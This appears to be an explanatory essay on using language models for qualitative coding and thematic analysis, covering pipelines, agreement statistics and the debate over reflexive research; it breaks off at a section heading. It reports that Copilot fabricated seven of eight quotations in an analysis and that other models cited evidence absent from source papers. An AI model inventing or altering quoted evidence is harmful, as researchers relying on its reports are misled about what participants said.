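# Can language models replace human interpretation in qualitative research?

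## Qualitative coding and how agreement is measured

Qualitative research works from non-numerical material, such as interviews, focus groups and open-ended survey answers. Analysts usually make sense of it by coding. They read closely, attach short labels to passages, group the labels into larger patterns and write an account of what the participants said and meant. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies, cites coding and theme-building that takes a person five to eight hours and a language model under ten minutes.

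Large language models are programs that generate text in response to written instructions, called prompts. Studies that use them for this kind of analysis began to appear after OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and most of those in the review used OpenAI's models. Whether such a program can replace the person who interprets the interviews depends partly on what that person was meant to produce, and qualitative researchers disagree about that. Some want coding that any trained colleague would reproduce, while others think that researchers who want this misunderstand the task.

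### From one answer to a finding

Suppose that a hospital interviews patients about going home after an operation. One of them (she and the hospital are invented) gives this answer:

> The nurse gave me the leaflet and asked if I had any questions. I said no. She had six people waiting, you could see that. My daughter looked it all up that night.

A code is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage to record what it says or means. Here an analyst might attach "relative finds information" to the last sentence and "holds back questions to spare staff" to the two before it. The first code records semantic meaning, which is what a speaker states openly, in this case that her daughter looked things up. The second records latent meaning, which is what a speaker implies, assumes or leaves unsaid. The patient never mentions having had a question, but the analyst infers it from her remark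 about the queue and from the search that same night. In *One size fits all?*, Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists whose 2006 paper set out the best-known version of this method, treat semantic and latent meaning as ends of a spectrum, and plenty of interview talk falls between them.

The analyst could have arrived at these codes in different ways. Deductive coding applies an existing codebook, a list of codes with definitions and rules for applying them. The hospital's codebook might contain the entry "unmet information need: apply when a participant goes home without information she wanted". A strict coder would leave this passage blank because the patient doesn't report wanting any information, while a more generous coder would infer the want and apply the code. The entry evidently needs another sentence saying whether inferred wants count, and much of the work of writing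 a codebook is adding such clarifications.

Inductive coding develops codes from the text itself. For example, an analyst might create the code "Holds back questions to spare staff" after reading this answer, but probably wouldn't have listed it beforehand. Braun and Clarke use "inductive" to mean grounded in the data rather than free of assumptions, since assumptions about people and knowledge shape any reading. Of the 56 studies of language models that Yi and colleagues reviewed, 36 used inductive coding and another 12 combined both approaches.

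A theme is a pattern of meaning that an analyst builds from several codes and uses to present findings. If other patients' interviews produced the codes "apologises for ringing the ward" and "waits to see if the pain passes", these could combine with the code about holding back questions to support a theme such as "patients ration their claims on busy staff". A heading like "communication at discharge" would instead collect everything said on the subject. Braun and Clarke, in *Everything changes… well some things do*, call such a heading a topic summary, and illustrate the difference with disabled people shopping for clothes. Under "barriers", an analyst can list missing toilets, steps without handrails and changing rooms too small for a walking frame. A theme about ableism in the built environment would draw on much the same data but make a claim about them. Topic summaries often follow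 the interview questions so closely that an analyst could name them before reading any transcripts.

The written finding might read, "Several patients left the ward with questions they had chosen not to ask. They did not want to take up the nurses' time, and relied on relatives instead." The patient's answer would appear underneath as evidence. The finding goes beyond her answer by including a choice she does not describe and by replacing the six people waiting with "the nurses' time". A reader may well accept both changes, but needs to see her answer to judge them.

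### Three ideas of a good analysis

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding or building themes in qualitative data through coding. Braun and Clarke divide it into coding reliability, codebook and reflexive approaches, which share many procedures but have different standards of quality.

In coding reliability approaches, researchers fix the themes and the codebook early, sometimes before the analysis starts. Two or more coders then apply the codebook independently, the team calculates how often they agree, and the coders settle the remaining differences by discussion. These approaches treat coding as good when it does not depend on who did it. If two coders code the same passage differently, the team has to revise the code's definition or retrain a coder. These approaches are closely related to content analysis, which sorts text into categories and counts how often each occurs.

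Codebook approaches also use a structured list of codes and settle at least some themes early, but they do not usually judge quality by agreement between coders. Researchers at Britain's National Centre for Social Research developed a well-known example, framework analysis, in the 1980s for policy studies, where a client has set questions and a deadline, and where several people may each code a different share of the interviews. A good result answers those questions in a form that practitioners can act on, and topic summaries are often what the client needs. The philosophy behind such work varies. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* points out that some codebook researchers assume an objective reality that careful analysis can observe, while others assume that we can know reality only through language and culture.

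Reflexive thematic analysis, Braun and Clarke's own form of the method, treats the researcher's position as a resource and rejects the idea of accurate coding. It has no codebook. Codes change as the reading goes on, themes come at the end, and one researcher can do all of it alone. A former ward nurse reading the patient's answer might focus on the queue and a patient advocate on the silence, and neither reading would serve to correct the other. A good result is a rich interpretation, organised around a central idea, from a researcher who has been open about the assumptions behind it. In *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2024) say that "deductive" in reflexive work means reading the data through a theory, not sorting passages under codes that the theory supplies. They call demonstrating the reliability of coding in reflexive work "illogical,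 incoherent and ultimately meaningless". Some researchers conclude that nobody can delegate reflexive analysis to a model at all.

Published research often mixes these standards. When Braun and Clarke reviewed 31 health promotion papers that cited their work, they found topic summaries presented as reflexive themes, and authors who professed a constructionist philosophy while taking steps to "minimise bias". Studies of language models do the same. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026) wrote coding rules that they describe as aligned with reflexive analysis, then scored every coder, human and machine, on agreement with an expert panel. They acknowledge that the panel's coding represents consensus, not objective truth, but a reflexive researcher would still say that the scores don't address her question. Nguyen-Trung and Friese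 (2026) make this objection in general terms. According to Glessmer's summary in *Currently reading Nguyen-Trung & Friese (2026)*, they argue that using agreement statistics to "prove" that a model can do reflexive work means judging one kind of research by the rules of another.

### How a model pipeline works

A researcher can paste a transcript into a chatbot and ask for themes, but most of the more careful studies run a chain of separate prompts, with ordinary software between them to store, sort and link the results. The steps come in roughly the same order across studies, though the details differ.

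Before coding begins, someone transcribes the recordings, removes names and marks who is speaking, and software then splits the text into segments. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, tested their pipeline on segments of 2,048 words, each overlapping the next by 200 words so that a remark near a cut kept some of its context. Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, split Danish family-history interviews into much shorter segments of two consecutive questions with their answers. They expected even shorter segments to lose context and yield near-duplicate codes. Longer ones gave less stable output in early trials, but they did not test this systematically, and their model, Mistral 7B, was small. They chose it partly because it can run on a local machine, which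 keeps the interviews private. Some researchers also split the input for larger models. *Evaluating Human and LLM-Generated Thematic Analysis in HRI for Vulnerable Populations* (2026), a robotics study with 31 participants, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran the coding in four batches out of concern that quality would drop on a very long input.

Where a transcript is divided into segments can affect how it is coded. If one segment of the invented interview ended at "I said no", the model would see a patient with no questions. The queue and the daughter would appear in the next segment, separated from the answer they relate to.

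The model then receives each segment with a prompt, which usually describes the study and its participants, explains the task and prescribes an output format that software can read. For deductive coding, the prompt includes the codebook. For inductive coding, researchers ask the model for new codes, each with a supporting quotation or a short justification, sometimes both. In the pipeline of Yi and colleagues, GPT-4o mini produced a fixed number of codes for every segment, 20 by default, each with a label of 5 to 12 words and a description of 40 to 80 words. The software gave each quotation an identifier that linked it to the speaker's turn. Such links make a quote check possible, in which a person compares each quotation's wording, speaker and context with the transcript and judges whether the quotation supports the code.

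Coding a text piece by piece produces a long, repetitive list of codes. For example, one segment may be coded "did not ask questions" and another "reluctance to question nurse". To merge such codes, Yi and colleagues first combined those with identical names and added up their frequencies. They then measured how similar the remaining codes were in meaning and, for each sufficiently similar pair, had the model decide whether the two were equivalent, one was a special case of the other, or they were unrelated. Software merged equivalent codes, folded rare codes into broader ones, and dropped rare codes that had no broader code to join. Dropping these codes keeps the codebook tidy, but something only one patient mentioned can disappear before a person has seen it.

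The remaining codes go back to the model for grouping and summarising. Yi and colleagues had it group codes into subthemes and subthemes into themes, with a label and a description for each. A further prompt asked it to look for duplicates, themes that were too broad or too narrow, and themes that rested on very few quotations. This cycle repeated until the model suggested no substantial change in a full pass or reached the maximum number of rounds. Jeldtoft and Yousef built their themes more gradually. The model drafted a first set from 12 randomly chosen codes, then took the other codes one at a time, assigning each to an existing theme or setting it aside. Whenever 20 codes were unassigned, the model received a new sample of 12 and could add themes.

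People review the model's work at different points. In *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis* (2025), researchers reviewed GPT-4's output after each stage. They approved the codes before the model grouped them, then checked whether the codes in each candidate theme shared a meaning or only looked similar. Other pipelines run from transcript to themes without pausing for review, and rely on records that let someone retrace the steps afterwards. Yi and colleagues log every merge, split and deletion, so a reader can trace a theme back to the turn in the transcript that contains its evidence. The reader must still judge whether that evidence supports the theme.

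### Measuring agreement

Most studies test how well a model codes by comparing its coding with a reference coding, a human coding used as the standard. This reference is only an agreed reading. Hill and colleagues produced theirs by having one researcher code a focus group transcript, a second review that coding, and a third settle what the first two could not resolve.

In this example, each combination of a passage and a code counts as one yes-or-no decision, so a hundred passages and ten codes make 1,000 decisions. Suppose the reference coding marks 80 of them as positive, meaning the code applies, and the model marks 50 as positive, of which 25 match the reference.

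| | Reference applies the code | Reference does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model applies the code | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Model does not | 55 | 895 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of decisions on which the two agree. Here that is 25 plus 895 out of 1,000, or 92%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 895 decisions that both left blank. A program that never applied a code would also score 92%, because it would match all 920 of the reference's blanks.

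Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are attempts to deal with this by correcting for chance. All have the same basic form, which Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, sets out:

coefficient = (pₐ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₐ is the observed agreement, 0.92 in the example, and pₑ is the agreement that one would expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The coefficients differ in how they estimate chance. For kappa, with two coders who apply the code at rates p₁ and p₂,

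pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The reference applies codes at a rate of 0.08 and the model at 0.05, so pₑ is 0.08 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.95, or 0.878. Two coders who applied codes at random at those rates would agree on almost 88% of decisions. With observed agreement of 0.92, kappa is (0.92 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878), or about 0.34.

AC1 uses the average of the two rates, p₊ = (p₁ + p₂) / 2, and a different estimate of chance:

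pₑ = 2p₊(1 − p₊)

With p₊ at 0.065, pₑ is about 0.12, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 0.91. Another coefficient gives 0.34 for the same thousand decisions.

The gap arises because the codes are rare. If both coders had applied the code to half the passages and still agreed on 92%, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84. As a code becomes rarer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement rises towards 1, leaving little room to do better than chance. Gwet gives a case in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people, yet a close relative of kappa is slightly below zero, a result he considers absurd. He argues that coders guess only some of the time, and that when nearly every decision falls in one category there is little sign of guessing, so the correction for chance should be small.

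His argument is strong, but AC1 has a weakness of its own. The program that never applies a code would also get an AC1 of 0.91, slightly higher before rounding than the model that found 25 of the passages. Its kappa would be exactly 0. This is a serious limitation of AC1 for a researcher who wants to know whether a model can find something uncommon in a set of interviews.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem with rare codes as kappa, as Gwet (2015) shows in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*. It estimates chance agreement from how often all the coders together use each code. Its practical advantages are that it works with more than two coders and with missing decisions, and that it can give partial credit when the categories have an order. In the example, alpha is about 0.34.

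Other measures ignore the passages that neither coder marked. Sensitivity is the share of passages carrying a code in the reference coding that another coder also finds, here 25 of 80, or 31%. Precision is the share of the other coder's marks that the reference confirms, here 25 of the model's 50, or 50%. F1 combines the two as twice the matches divided by the sum of both coders' marks, here 50 / 130, or 0.38. Overcoding, which means applying codes more often than the reference coding does, tends to raise sensitivity and lower precision. The model in this example undercoded, applying the code less often than the reference did.

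| Measure | Model in the example | Program that never applies a code |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.34 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Sensitivity | 31% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.38 | 0 |

These invented figures are close to real ones. In October 2025, Hill and colleagues gave ten codes and one transcript to two human analysts and three model-based systems, among them ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Neither group had seen the panel's coding. On average, a code applied to 7.8% of the segments. The systems agreed with the panel on 93.5% of decisions and the human analysts on 92.7%. Kappa was 0.34 for both groups, while AC1 was 0.93 and 0.92 respectively, and sensitivity was 30% and 34%. Both groups therefore missed about two-thirds of what the panel had marked. The comparison is small, but it is a reason not to treat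 low sensitivity as a defect peculiar to machines.

Agreement coefficients can also diverge in the same way between two human coders. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), two people labelled 1,482 social media posts with ten codes. They agreed on 94.9% of decisions, with an AC1 of 0.93 but a kappa and alpha of about 0.51. Because several codes were rare, the study uses AC1 as its main measure and also reports kappa and alpha.

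Researchers often judge these coefficients against fixed thresholds. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows Krippendorff's, under which an alpha of 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative and anything lower is unreliable. For kappa, many papers use the bands Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, where 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves conceded the bands were arbitrary. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, and the example shows why, since the model's coding would be "fair" by its kappa and "almost perfect" by its AC1. If a study reports the four counts behind its coefficients separately for each code, readers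 can calculate any of these measures themselves.

### Why agreement does not establish validity

All these measures describe how closely two codings match. They do not measure whether a coding is valid, meaning that the passage supports it. Two coders working through the discharge interviews might both take "I said no" at face value and apply the code "satisfied with information". They would agree perfectly, but both would have overlooked the queue and the daughter. Coders who have trained together on one codebook are fairly likely to share such an oversight.

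Models can share errors too, particularly when the "coders" are several runs of one model or several models from one family. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which compares coding by eight models over three runs each, cautions that the usual alpha thresholds cannot certify validity under those conditions. Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. In *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), three models from NVIDIA, Google and Alibaba each coded 55 research papers five times. Their alpha was 0.83 for identifying which agreement statistic a paper used, but 0.54 for the harder question of whether the paper had used it properly. Some of the quotations the models gave as evidence could not be found in the papers, so part of the agreement had no demonstrable basis in the text, although the codes themselves may still have been correct.

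In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. They measured agreement on each message as the number of codes two coders shared divided by the number of codes either had used. Agreement averaged 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between humans and models, which most studies would read as a failure by the models. An education specialist then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 human-model pairs where the specialist had a preference, they preferred the human set 51.5% of the time, a difference from 50% that is well within chance.

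The differences were larger for individual codes. On "ELA Skills Development", which covers reading and writing skills, the human coders overlapped with one another at 0.48, close to their overall average. Yet where only one side had applied the code, the specialist endorsed 61% of the models' applications and 30% of the humans'. Liu and colleagues conclude that their coders had shared too narrow an understanding of the code. On "Tiered Scaffolding", meaning support pitched at different levels of ability, the specialist endorsed 86% of the human applications and 27% of the models'. These percentages rest on small numbers, typically about 18 disputed pairs per code, and on one specialist's judgement. The researchers acknowledge that another specialist might have sided with the human coders throughout. Even so, it is hard to treat overlap with human coders as a proxy for quality when an informed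 reader who doesn't know the source does not reliably prefer the human version.

Low agreement does not necessarily mean that anyone has made a mistake. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites evidence that people still disagree about what a text implies even when they have more context and there are more raters. In the patient's answer, one analyst hears a woman who held back her questions because the nurse was busy. Another hears a woman who had no questions, felt some sympathy for an overworked nurse, and has a daughter who likes to look things up. The transcript allows both readings. If the team persuaded one analyst to adopt the other's reading, it would report a higher kappa without learning anything more about the patient.

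## Deciding which parts of an analysis to give to a model

Some qualitative researchers object to language models for reasons that don't depend on how closely a model's coding agrees with a human's. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, an open letter signed by 419 researchers from 32 countries, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) call models inappropriate at every stage of reflexive analysis, including initial coding. They argue that models cannot make meaning, that this kind of research is work for people to do with and about other people, and that the technology harms the environment and the workers behind it, many of them in the Global South.

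The letter covers less of qualitative research than its reputation suggests, because it concerns Big Q research. *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) contrasts Big Q research, which includes reflexive thematic analysis, with small q research, which seeks replicable results, as coding reliability approaches do. Fine and Louise Kidder coined the terms decades earlier. The letter even accepts that software can do content analysis, because counting words does not depend on interpretation. Some of its sentences are broader, though. In *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, De Paoli (2025) quotes the statement that qualitative research "should remain a distinctly human practice" and reads it as a claim about the whole field. A separate position paper by Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) argues that generative AI is not methodologically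 valid in qualitative inquiry as a whole. A hospital that wants to count unmet information needs could accept the letter and still use a model, but it would have to disagree with the position paper.

### Whether a model can make meaning

Written out as premises, the first ground runs roughly like this:

1. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning from what participants said.
2. Making meaning requires an understanding of language and of the world.
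3. A language model predicts text from statistical patterns and has no such understanding.
4. A model therefore cannot carry out reflexive analysis.
5. Researchers therefore should not use a model at any stage of it.

Critics have mostly attacked the third step. De Paoli borrows his reply from Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. De Paoli argues that we cannot observe understanding in other people either, so we judge them by what they produce and should judge models the same way. If an analysis and its justification meet accepted standards, he thinks it is a category mistake to reject the analysis because no human mind produced it. This reply works well against specific predictions that can be tested, such as a colleague's claim that models will never grasp irony, but less well against the general claim that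 models lack understanding. When we credit a colleague with understanding the patient who said "I said no", we rely on the colleague's written codes and also assume that the colleague has had experiences like standing in queues and keeping quiet to spare someone trouble.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is weaker. Highlighter pens and the software many researchers use to store their codes cannot make meaning, yet nobody concludes that reflexive researchers must do without them. To justify the fifth step, the signatories need the further premise that even the early stages of analysis are interpretive and shape everything that follows. This is plausible for coding, because a researcher who finds "satisfied with information" already attached to the patient's answer begins from a reading she did not make and may never think to change it. It is much less plausible for transcription,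 or for a search that collects every passage mentioning a relative. Part of the premise could also be tested by comparing how researchers read the same interviews with and without seeing a model's codes.

### Whether the analyst must be a person

The second ground concerns the analyst's position, meaning the background and commitments from which someone reads:

1. Reflexive analysis requires an analyst who reads from a position and examines how it shapes the reading.
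2. A model has no position of its own to examine.
3. Whatever a model produces is therefore not reflexive analysis, however much it resembles it.

Besides this argument about method, the letter makes a moral claim that people should do the work of understanding other people's lives. A researcher can accept either claim without the other, and might, for example, agree that only a person can do reflexive analysis but see nothing wrong with a machine doing some other kind.

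The second premise needs some defence, because models have slants, which they acquire from their training text and later tuning. In *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer propose that researchers study and document those slants much as they already examine their own assumptions, a practice they call technological reflexivity. Karhu and colleagues doubt that researchers can do this properly, because it is hard to find out what a model was trained on and how that affects its interpretations. Researchers can find out what fully open models such as Olmo were trained on, because the developers publish the training data and methods. But a list of training documents still does not explain why the model attached a particular code to a particular answer.

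Part of the argument would still hold even if the explanation were complete, because the researcher would be the one doing the examining. A former ward nurse can explain that she noticed the queue because she used to have six people waiting for her, and she can reconsider when a patient advocate challenges her. A model could generate the same explanation on request, but without ever having worked on a ward.

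*Engaged and Responsible Scholarship* (2025) argues that putting a model between researchers and the people they study distorts the conditions in which sound knowledge can emerge. Karhu and colleagues distinguish this arrangement from one in which the model works in parallel, as a separate analyst coding the same material, and think neither suits Big Q research. A researcher working in parallel with a model still reads the interviews, but one who questions a model about them may see only the passages it selects.

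### Worse findings and different findings

This debate mixes two claims. The first is that a model's findings are shallower, less accurate or less well supported than a person's. The second is that a model's findings are a different kind of thing, even if every word is the same. Evidence about output helps us assess the first claim but is hardly relevant to the second.

Before the letter, Jowsey led an experiment that tested the first. As De Paoli recounts it, her team gave Microsoft's Copilot five open datasets and one prompt asking for every phase of a thematic analysis and a report of no more than 800 words. One dataset held interviews with 12 parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who work with such parents. Copilot's output, from September 2024, contained eight themes, all about the parents. Copilot had fabricated seven of its eight quotations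 and altered the other. The original researchers' article had 60 quotations, 57 of them verbatim and three modified.

De Paoli reanalysed the same interviews with GPT-4o in December 2025. He had the model code one interview at a time, then merged duplicate codes and grouped the rest into themes in separate steps. This produced themes for both groups, and he traced all 21 quotations he sampled to the transcripts. He blames the earlier failure on the design of the experiment.

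De Paoli's result shows that Copilot's failure does not generalise to every use of a model, but it is weaker evidence that the system produced a good analysis. He changed both the tool and the procedure, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Four of the 21 quotations had words missing from the middle, and the example he prints has nothing to mark the gap. He matched the new themes to the published ones himself, mainly by comparing their labels. Several of those labels, such as "Support Systems and Community", are what Braun and Clarke would call topic summaries. He also doubts that the system did better than the original researchers.

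Suppose that a former ward nurse and a model separately analyse the discharge interviews. Both arrive at the theme "patients ration their claims on busy staff", support it with the same passages and describe it in the same words. Anyone who predicted that the model's finding would be worse was wrong in this case. The signatories could still hold that only the nurse's finding is reflexive, because only she can describe the position from which she read the interviews.

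The value of an interpretation can depend on who made it, as with a letter of reference. If two letters praised a student in identical words, an admissions tutor would value only the one from a teacher who knew her. The comparison is imperfect, because the model's theme rests on the same interviews as the nurse's and a reader can check it against them. That check is probably enough for a hospital deciding whether to telephone patients after discharge. The hospital wants to know whether patients are holding back questions, and it matters little who proposed the theme once someone has confirmed the evidence. But some readers want a particular person's considered interpretation. If the nurse published the model's theme beneath a statement about her years on the ward, she would mislead those readers, even though the theme was well supported.

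This is why the two sides often argue about different things. In *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, published in *Times Higher Education*, Goh (2026) objects that the letter contradicts what researchers find when they use models carefully. A reader commented on the article that the letter's argument seemed conceptual, not empirical. The reader is right about the letter's central argument, but that does not show that the argument succeeds or that researchers with other aims need to accept it.

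### Replies to the letter

Most of the replies agree with the letter that a person should control the interpretation, but dispute that this requires a ban. In *Beyond Binary Positions*, Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) compare models with the software researchers already use to organise qualitative data. They argue that a model can legitimately support reflexive work under "close researcher leadership and control", and warn that rejecting models entirely could isolate qualitative research from developments elsewhere.

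Two of them, Nguyen-Trung and Friese, have described how such support might work. By Glessmer's account, they agree with the signatories that a chatbot asked to "code" a dataset produces something that only looks like coding. But they regard coding as a workaround for the fact that people cannot hold dozens of interviews in memory at once, and they would rather question a model about the data. The model would supply summaries, quotations and contrasting views, and the researcher would work out how and why they matter. They see thinking with a model as an extension of existing practice, since reflexive researchers already think with books, diagrams and colleagues.

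Coding also makes someone read every line, a benefit this proposal could lose. A researcher who only asks questions will mostly learn about what she thought to ask. Nguyen-Trung and Friese themselves warn that researchers who have not engaged deeply with their data may be unable to tell which conclusions it supports. Glessmer likes the idea of using a model to find half-remembered passages but is wary of its summaries, which can sound plausible enough that a researcher short of time accepts them.

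Trisha Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI* (2026), shares the letter's concerns about meaning, reflexivity, bias and the environment, but does not think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. She wants researchers to ask who holds epistemic authority, meaning who decides what the interviews mean. Her distinction between analysis led by a model and analysis led by a person is more useful than asking whether a model is "just a tool", because the same tool can serve either. However, researchers can lose this authority gradually. In the pipeline that Yi and colleagues built, software discards some rare codes before anyone sees them. A researcher who approves the resulting themes in an afternoon formally makes the final decision, but she did not decide which codes to leave out.

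Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer suggest asking a language model for rival readings of a passage, or for cases that contradict an emerging theme. They base their argument on the history of earlier tools. Around 2013, qualitative researchers became interested in topic models, which group words and documents that tend to go together. Word embeddings, which came next, represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Early versions gave a word the same numbers wherever it appeared, so "state" was represented identically in "nation state" and "static state". Today's language models adjust the representation to the surrounding text. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer see this as a considerable advance for researchers who care about what words mean in context, whether or not the model understands anything.

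The history shows that reflexive researchers have worked with computation for years without giving up interpretation, but it is a less reliable guide to what happens next. A topic model returned lists of words that were useless until somebody interpreted them, so the researcher more or less had to keep control of the interpretation. A chatbot returns finished sentences, which a researcher can paste into a report. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer acknowledge that the conversational interface has changed how people use these tools, and they require the researcher to keep interpretive control.

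Other critics object to the letter's absolutism. *Why We Should Reject to Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes any categorical rejection, and De Paoli thinks the intuition that machines are unlike people is a poor basis for one. But a categorical rule is to be expected from people who think reflexive analysis is by definition something a person does. Goh's objection is more practical. He cites a study of 371 transcripts of schoolchildren's discussions, which would have taken two research assistants most of an academic year. Few teams can afford that, so a ban would leave many people's accounts unanalysed. Goh runs a company that sells AI for qualitative analysis, but his point about cost still holds.

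Goh also argues that a model can prompt reflexivity in researchers without being reflexive itself. In the study of schoolchildren, the model counted a pupil's personal anecdote as evidence for an argument where the human analysts had dismissed it, and the disagreement made them reconsider what they meant by reasoning. This is a good example of a model helping reflexive work, but the disagreement could arise only because people had analysed the same material themselves. Goh's other evidence, a 96% agreement with expert analysts, is hard to interpret without knowing how common the codes were.

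Jowsey, Lupton and their co-authors do not appear to have published a formal reply to these papers. Lupton answered some early comments online and, according to De Paoli, asked whether AI worship was a new religion. Jowsey gave an interview for Nature's *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI* (2026), which describes its subjects as "sick of arguing about it". The letter's inference that no stage may involve a model because a model cannot interpret therefore still seems to lack a published defence against the replies.

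### Harm to the environment and to workers

The third ground is the harm that models cause, regardless of what they can do. According to Glessmer, in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, the signatories call this an ethical objection more than a methodological one, but see it as connected to the other two. The harms include data centres' energy use and the treatment of people who label data and filter toxic content. Karhu and colleagues cite research documenting low wages, wage theft and exposure to disturbing material among data workers.

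Unlike the first two grounds, this one applies to transcription as much as to interpretation, to small q research as much as to Big Q, and equally to using a chatbot to write emails. How much it matters in a given project depends on how much computing the work needs and who supplies it. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer point to smaller models that use less energy, and to community projects that take more care over where their training data comes from. Greenhalgh looks to governance for a remedy, and Karhu and colleagues relay the argument that individual researchers cannot be expected to reform an industry that a few companies control. That is a fair point about who should fix the problem, but it is no reason to criticise a researcher who would rather not contribute to it.

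### What better models would change

Better models and procedures would most weaken the objections about performance. Either can reduce invented quotations and missing participants, and De Paoli's reanalysis suggests that some of these faults were already avoidable in 2025. Some critics predict permanent limits. De Paoli quotes Nguyen and Welch, who argue that the limits come from the basic design of current models and that neither better prompts nor greater scale will remove them. This is a prediction about what models can do, so evidence could disprove it.

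It is harder to say whether better models would weaken the claim about understanding. If a model regularly identified what patients left unsaid, it would be more difficult to explain what its lack of understanding amounts to in practice. But someone who believes that meaning comes from living a human life would have no reason to change their mind, since no result on any set of transcripts would give the model such a life. The argument from position is similar, because a more capable model might describe the biases in its training very accurately and still have no experience of hospitals to reflect on.

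Karhu and colleagues doubt that researchers learn as much from reading a model's output as from working directly with participants and data. More reliable models could make this problem worse, because busy researchers would have less reason to open the transcripts and would know less about the people they are writing about. This may be acceptable when the main product of the research is a report, but it is a serious loss for a doctoral student who is learning to interpret, or for a ward manager who might have treated patients differently after reading fifty of their interviews.

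Better models also create a problem for the letter's opponents. In Causal Map's *What is the Point of Us. A Sci-Fi Story for Researchers* (2025), a signatory of the reply that Friese organised recounts a friend's challenge to the reply's "just a tool" defence. The friend says that researchers may lead the process today, but tomorrow the AI will not need them. If a model usually interpreted the data better than the researcher did, it would be hard to justify her control over the analysis on grounds of quality. Friese and colleagues would then need a reason for that control that does not depend on the model's weaknesses, and the letter's second ground is an obvious candidate.

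### Questions to settle before delegating

Before using a model, a researcher needs to know what kind of finding she wants, but she does not have to resolve the whole dispute. If the hospital wants to know how many patients went home without information they had asked for, a model that applies a clear definition might serve as well as a person, and the first two grounds of the letter barely apply. If it wants a researcher's interpretation of why patients keep quiet, the grounds apply in full, at least to any step that involves deciding what an answer means. Karhu and colleagues fear that the speed of models will draw researchers towards small q questions, so it is safer to choose the question before the tool. They also suggest that small q studies could leave out the human analyst if several models agree closely enough, but this is too optimistic because models can share the same mistakes.

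Someone also has to answer for the finding. That person should be able to explain to a colleague, or to the patient herself, why "I said no" supports a theme about rationing claims on staff, and saying that the model put it there doesn't explain this. A researcher can answer for a step she did not carry out, as professors do for their assistants' work, but only if she keeps the judgement herself, which means knowing enough about how the step was done and having read enough of the material to defend the result or withdraw it.

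Participants also have an interest in which tasks a model does. *Voices of Researchers* (2025) surveyed 214 qualitative researchers in 2024, and their concerns included privacy, consent, authorship and loss of depth. Running a model on a local computer helps protect privacy by keeping an interview away from a technology company, but it does not establish that the person interviewed agreed to have a machine interpret it. A patient might be happy for software to transcribe her words but still expect a person to interpret her silences. A consent form can tell her which tasks a model will do, where her words will go, and whether a person will read the whole interview.

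Consent is more difficult with older data. The parents and practitioners in De Paoli's reanalysis gave their interviews in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots of this kind were available. He asked for and received the UK Data Archive's permission to use a model. But an archive's permission is not the same as a participant's, and people who agreed to let other researchers read their words may not have imagined this use. *Open with Care!* argues that large-scale reuse of this kind makes unconditional sharing of qualitative data untenable.

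Finally, the researcher should ask whether anyone would notice if the model got a step wrong. Omissions are much harder to notice than errors that appear in the output. Copilot's report on the parenting study had no themes about practitioners, and Jowsey's team could recognise the gap because human researchers had already published an analysis of the same interviews. A new study would have no earlier analysis to compare with. The hospital could catch an invented quotation by searching the transcript, but it would not learn that the model had left out the patient's remark about the queue unless somebody had read her interview.

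## Applying a codebook written by people

In deductive coding, people have already decided what to look for, so a model has less to work out than in other kinds of analysis. The task is also easier to test, because people and models can apply the same definitions to the same text. Much of the best evidence for language models in qualitative research therefore comes from deductive coding. Even here, agreement between models and human coders ranges from no better than chance to nearly that of two experienced coders, sometimes within a single project.

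### One main need per transcript

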